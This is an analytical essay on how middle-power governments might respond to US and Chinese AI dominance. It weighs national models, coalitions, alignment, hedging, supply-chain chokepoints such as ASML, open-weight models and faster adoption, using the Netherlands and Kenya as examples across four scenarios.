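None of the remedies that other governments are pursuing would give that voter in Jakarta a say over American or Chinese AI developers. Most aim to secure access to AI, or to limit the damage if a supplier withdraws it. A government's choice of remedy is still evidence of which complaint it has. A government that willingly ties itself to a single superpower cannot mind domination very much. If it pays for a national model when it could buy access to better ones, it must want something besides the benefits of AI. This evidence is weaker for poor countries, which can afford few of the options.

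Seven remedies come up repeatedly: building national models, pooling resources with peers, aligning with one leader, hedging between the two, controlling a part of the supply chain that the leaders need, relying on open-weight models, and adopting AI faster than others.

### Versions of sovereign AI

Governments and think tanks describe most of the proposed remedies as routes to sovereign AI, so the phrase is a poor guide to what a country will control. A state may build its own model, run somebody else's model on its own machines, or only set the terms on which its agencies use foreign systems. Chatham House counts as sovereign any strategy that lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, including full alignment with a superpower. But Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that if the best models matter as much as they seem to, and Washington is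 as unreliable as it seems, a country needs a frontier model of its own, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre".

Chatham House considers complete self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) therefore proposes "modular sovereignty", in which a country keeps real control over the layers of the AI stack that matter most to it and manages its dependence in the others.

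South Korea has had the most success with national models. Its government supports several domestic consortia and makes them compete. Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. The Korean science ministry credits the country with eight in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China, though Stanford HAI's counts are lower for all three. Brookings finds South Korea's results striking for the money spent, though the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

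Japan has chosen a narrower target. Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, is developing models for robots, factories and hospitals. It plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still stop it from expanding. France's Mistral also depends on Nvidia chips, and it relies on Microsoft for finance and customers.

A national model that is some months behind the best is a good fallback when a foreign supplier cuts off access. It can also worsen the complaint about lost benefits. If a government forces its companies to use a weaker domestic model for the sake of independence, they become less productive. Leicht would accept that kind of protection only for a model that had reached the frontier.

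### Chatham House's four approaches

Chatham House recommends four approaches to middle powers: specialise, align, share or hedge.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML's chipmaking machines. The advice is to invest in one or two existing strengths and block foreign takeovers of the companies involved. Britain let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. At the time people saw the sale as a sign of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss.

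Some governments may not know where they are strong in the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with countries' actual positions in that chain and found that the documents tend to name familiar end products, such as language models, and overlook materials, packaging and networking hardware. A government that overlooks one of its strengths may let a foreign buyer acquire it cheaply.

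The United Arab Emirates is the model case of alignment with one superpower. It gave up hopes of full technological independence and offered capital and energy, and in return got access to advanced American models and a vast data centre project. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* also makes a case for importing frontier systems. Importers may get better terms now than later, since the United States has reason to win customers while it leads. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes that lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window for shaping how AI spreads.

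The risk is that the patron's priorities change. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence": a written agreement on when the patron may suspend access, domestic engineers who can evaluate the systems, and a plan for leaving.

Sharing means several countries buy computing power together, run joint research or bargain as a group. The European Union has gone furthest, but its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies and frontier models. Smaller groups, such as the Nordic countries or the Gulf states, might find it easier to agree.

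A country can hedge by mixing suppliers. Japan uses Nvidia chips, American clouds and American frontier models, but also pays for Japanese-language models for government services. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of cutting a country off in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. But the risks aren't independent if each supplier punishes customers for dealing with the other. Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft American letter saying that countries in Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain pact, could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. According to Brookings, nobody knows whether the State Department sent it. The draft did not name China, so its wording could also cover a project run by America's own allies.

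Hedging also takes skill. A government has to insist that systems from different suppliers work together, and even then it can gradually become dependent on one supplier as it stores more data in that supplier's formats and trains more staff on that supplier's systems.

### Remedies against complaints

The table shows what each remedy would do about the four complaints, for the country that adopts it.

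| Remedy | Lost benefits | Domination | Exclusion | Unequal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National model | Helps little, and can make things worse | Reduces it, except over chips | Helps little | Helps |
| Pooling with peers | Helps members, slowly | Reduces it for members | Gives members a say in their own project | Helps members |
| Aligning with one leader | Helps while the patron cooperates | Deepens it, unless a treaty limits the patron | Helps little | Makes the country a junior partner |
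| Hedging between both | Helps, at extra cost | Reduces it | Does nothing | Helps little |
| Holding a chokepoint | Helps if the leaders will trade | Makes it mutual | Gives some informal influence | Helps |
| Open-weight models | Help, some months late | End it for the downloaded copy, not for chips | Do nothing | Help little |
| Faster adoption | Helps most | Deepens it, unless the country can switch | Does nothing | Helps little |

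Faster adoption is the remedy most likely to resolve one complaint while worsening another, dependence on a foreign supplier. Leicht and Ball recommend it to countries that have strong institutions and industry but no frontier developer. If a tax office uses an American model for 5% of its cases and loses access, its staff can cover the work by staying late for a few weeks. But after five years of using the model for every case and letting most of its staff go, the office could not collect taxes without it. The supplier would then have much more power over the country, even if it had done nothing wrong and had become more generous. Brookings expects switching to become harder as foreign platforms move from offices into factories and machines, because data piles up in closed systems and workers learn one company's tools.

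Defenders of adoption could reply that a large customer also has some power, and that a country that refuses AI will be poor as well as weak. Both points are reasonable, and they support adopting AI quickly through systems that a country can move to another supplier, even if they are slightly worse.

The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues against the idea that European industry can thrive by building American frontier models into its factories. Caffarra's main objection is that if Europeans believe access to these models is worth almost anything, they will give American cloud companies cheap energy and quick permits and become more dependent on them. This is a strong argument against bad deals, but a weaker one against a factory owner using an American model who can switch to another next year.

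Alignment with the United States also deepens domination, although Chatham House calls the Emirates "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The United States has good reason to treat the Emirates well while it needs their money and electricity, but it keeps the power to interfere. A treaty could limit that power by listing the only grounds for suspending access and letting someone other than the American government decide whether those grounds applied. No middle power is known to have such a treaty.

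A country that controls a chokepoint, meaning a point in the supply chain that others cannot bypass, is less vulnerable to domination because the dependence is mutual. Washington cannot cut it off without risking retaliation. But other countries may suffer from the threats. If the Dutch government held back ASML's machines in a quarrel with Washington, chips would become scarcer for Kenya too, and Kenya has nothing to threaten anyone with. More generally, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure.

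Open-weight models do nothing about exclusion. A ministry that retrains one controls its own copy but has no influence over the developer's next models or safety tests.

National law is another possible remedy for exclusion, besides the seven, but so far it has constrained developers very little. Schwab and colleagues examined the AI rules of twenty middle-power jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

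Researchers disagree about how far the EU's rules reach beyond Europe. Some think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and only has to write extra documents for Europe. Others think the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that signs will probably follow them worldwide rather than pay for separate versions. If the second group is right, Europeans have some say over how Americans build AI without having a frontier model. That would be the best available answer to exclusion, but only for Europeans, because a user in Kenya would get the safety measures without having had any part in writing them.

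### The Netherlands in four possible worlds

How well these remedies work depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study from October, describes four possible worlds based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones. The four are "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World". In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large.

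The variables are not fully independent, as Winter-Levy acknowledges, since huge training runs could produce both fast progress and a growing lead. There is also a simpler connection:

gap in capability ≈ speed of progress × followers' delay

If cheap models stay six months behind the leading ones and progress doubles in speed, the gap in capability doubles too. A country that is content with six-month-old models today might therefore find models that are six months old in 2028 inadequate.

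The Netherlands is a good country to test, because it holds one of the strongest chokepoints and has no frontier model.

In a scenario where AI progress is fast and the gap between the best models and the rest is large, a few companies build systems that nobody can easily copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Winter-Levy expects security agencies to push for strict limits on who may use the best models. Allied governments might get some access, but the public would get very little. Open-weight models would be poor substitutes, so the Netherlands would need to use ASML as leverage. The Dutch commentary *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (Boekestijn, 2026) proposes withholding ASML machines from the United States if Europe is denied advanced American models, and holding talks with China if that fails.

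The threat is weaker than it sounds. The leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the Dutch would have to stop selling chipmaking machines there as well, harming a country that had done nothing to them. Machines already in the factories would keep running for some time, so the pressure would build slowly. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, which gives Washington leverage over the equipment business too. The threat might still deter, because neither side would want to find out how the dispute would end.

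**Fast progress, small gap.** The best models improve quickly, but cheap ones soon catch up. A Dutch hospital could choose among many suppliers or run its own copy of a model, so no government could do it much harm by withdrawing one. The danger is slow adoption, because companies that took three years to adopt each new system would lose to foreign ones that took six months. Faster adoption is the best remedy in this scenario, and it deepens domination least, because customers can switch suppliers.

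If the leading models stay well ahead of cheap ones but the frontier advances slowly, access to the leading models remains valuable and Washington can give some customers better access than others. But the Netherlands has time, because the frontier would barely advance during the four years a European project needs to train a frontier model. Pooling resources with other European countries is most attractive in this scenario, and the Dutch could use ASML as leverage to keep American models available until the European one was ready.

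If progress were slow and the gap small, AI would resemble other useful software. Dutch ministries could download models or buy them from the cheapest supplier, and spending tens of billions on a frontier model would be a waste. Domination would persist mainly through chips, and even that would be mild because older chips would stay useful for longer.

Winter-Levy concludes that supply chain leverage is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the worst ones. That is good advice for the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which have such leverage. Kenya does best in the two futures with a small gap, where it can download what it needs, and it has little to bargain with in the other two. Its best hope there may be electricity, since Chatham House thinks energy could be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030 and may offer middle powers their greatest leverage. But many countries can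 generate electricity, so it would give Kenya less leverage than the Netherlands gets from being the only country that makes ASML's machines.

At the end of 2026, AI progress is very fast, and the best open models are some months behind the frontier. That puts the world between the first two cases, and further acceleration would push it towards the first.

### Whether a coalition could work

Since no middle power can match the leaders alone, many proposals call for middle powers to work together. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin School called for a multinational partnership to build frontier AI. The school expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and China nearly $100 billion. Brookings estimates that just five American companies will have more than $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI. The figures do not cover quite the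 same things, but the spending a coalition would have to compete with has clearly grown.

Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. Of this, $275–300 billion would go on 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost $65 billion, including hundreds of millions for each of about seven founders. Buying existing European and Canadian AI companies would cost $25 billion, and renting computers until the new ones were ready would cost another $25 billion. Leicht also includes $80 billion for what he calls a package of bribes, made up of cheaper electricity and payments to regions that host data centres, to keep voters from turning against the project.

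At $125 billion a year, the project would spend less than a fifth of what the five American companies are spending. That might be enough, because a new laboratory would not have to serve billions of users, as those companies do. Leicht thinks the project could have a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well.

The existing projects are far smaller.

| Project | Size | Result or schedule | Source |
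|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition frontier laboratory | About $500 billion over four years | Proposal only | Leicht |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money, with at least €20 billion of private money hoped for | Tender opened in July 2026, first sites expected around mid-2028 | Brookings |
| Noetra (Japan) | About 27,500 Nvidia chips planned | General model due around fiscal 2028, robotics model around 2030 | Brookings |
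| Gaia-X (European cloud project) | Little capital | Years of standards work and pilots, no rival to the American clouds | Brookings |
| Five American companies | Over $700 billion in 2026 alone | Already running the leading clouds | Brookings |

The five American companies spend as much in eighteen days as the gigafactories' full €30 billion (about $35 billion). Noetra is solely a Japanese project, but Brookings would like other countries to build on it. Noetra plans to use less than 1% as many chips as Leicht's budget includes, though they are a newer type.

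Leicht objects to the coalition on political grounds. Treasuries would have to borrow heavily for a speculative venture with no obvious business case. The United States could refuse to sell it chips, threaten trade or security cooperation, and offer individual members a better deal if they left. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, which leaves the EU, Canada and Australia. The project would even need American coding agents to get started. Leicht concludes that the project offers the only true sovereignty available but almost certainly will not happen.

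In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. The worry is fair, because Leicht also dismisses the obvious compromise, a cheaper laboratory that stays some months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that if Washington withholds its best models, second-best ones will not help, and if it doesn't, countries should import those instead of building their own.

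Leicht's argument leaves out temporary cut-offs like the one in June. A customer facing such interruptions would find its own model very useful, even if it were slightly weaker. Leicht grants that laboratories that build such models have their uses, and would encourage them if they cost little, but the argument undervalues insurance against short disruptions.

Brookings argues for a less ambitious coalition, which would leave general-purpose frontier models to others and concentrate on AI for physical industry, where American companies are less established. China is already strong there, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the coalition would avoid competing on price. It would sell to hospitals, power grids, railways and telecoms networks, whose owners may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

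Governments would pay for much of this as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so 0.5% of that spending would equal all the public money for the gigafactories. Companies could also borrow against the revenue from binding orders. Airbus succeeded partly because it had launch customers, a balance sheet and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft, all of which Gaia-X lacked.

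Brookings acknowledges that the plan has a large funding gap. The plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most likely European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. Common EU borrowing would face legal challenges, and changes to the EU's long-term budget need every member's consent. Purchase commitments can fill part of the gap, but someone still has to pay for the chips before hospitals receive anything.

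The two proposals also differ on whom to recruit and how to treat Washington. Brookings would build its coalition around Japan and South Korea, two countries that Leicht expects to stay out. The difference arises partly because an industrial project threatens the United States much less than a rival frontier laboratory. Leicht would threaten to withhold lithography machines and memory chips if Washington blocked chip sales. Brookings thinks such threats would invite the confrontation a coalition should avoid. Under Leicht's plan, members would also use their leverage to protect the laboratory and couldn't use it again to bargain for American models.

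Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic. In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), written after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November, he describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. Dependence is the best reason to form a coalition, but it is also the main obstacle, because a country that relies on American troops, markets and software has a lot to lose by joining. The EU's record supports the pessimists. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, and member states still compete over who will host the computers and whose company will lead.

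A frontier laboratory on Leicht's scale therefore looks very unlikely without another shock like the one in June. The industrial coalition is more plausible, at least as a few projects with real customers. Its members would still rent American frontier models or download Chinese ones, but nobody abroad could switch off their railways. That would address the most dangerous part of the complaint about domination, but little of the complaint about exclusion.

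### Countries outside the third bloc

A successful coalition would do much less for countries that could not join. Brookings proposes that members get access in proportion to what they contribute in money, technology, energy, data or orders. It names Canada, India, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries as possible later members, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Leicht would let other countries buy guaranteed access at a tier below membership, without full voting rights.

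Both rules are sensible ways to stop members from benefiting without contributing, but they also reproduce, on a smaller scale, what the members object to in Washington. Kenya and Bolivia would each gain a third seller, which has some value, but they would be buying a system that others controlled and would have no vote on how it was run.

The coalition could avoid much of this by publishing its models' weights, so that Kenya could keep a copy whatever the members later decided. It could also give a few seats to countries that contribute nothing. But Leicht's laboratory is supposed to earn money eventually by selling its models, and it would lose sales if anyone could download them. Free seats would make members ask why they were paying. If the members accepted these drawbacks, it would show that they object to more than their own rank.
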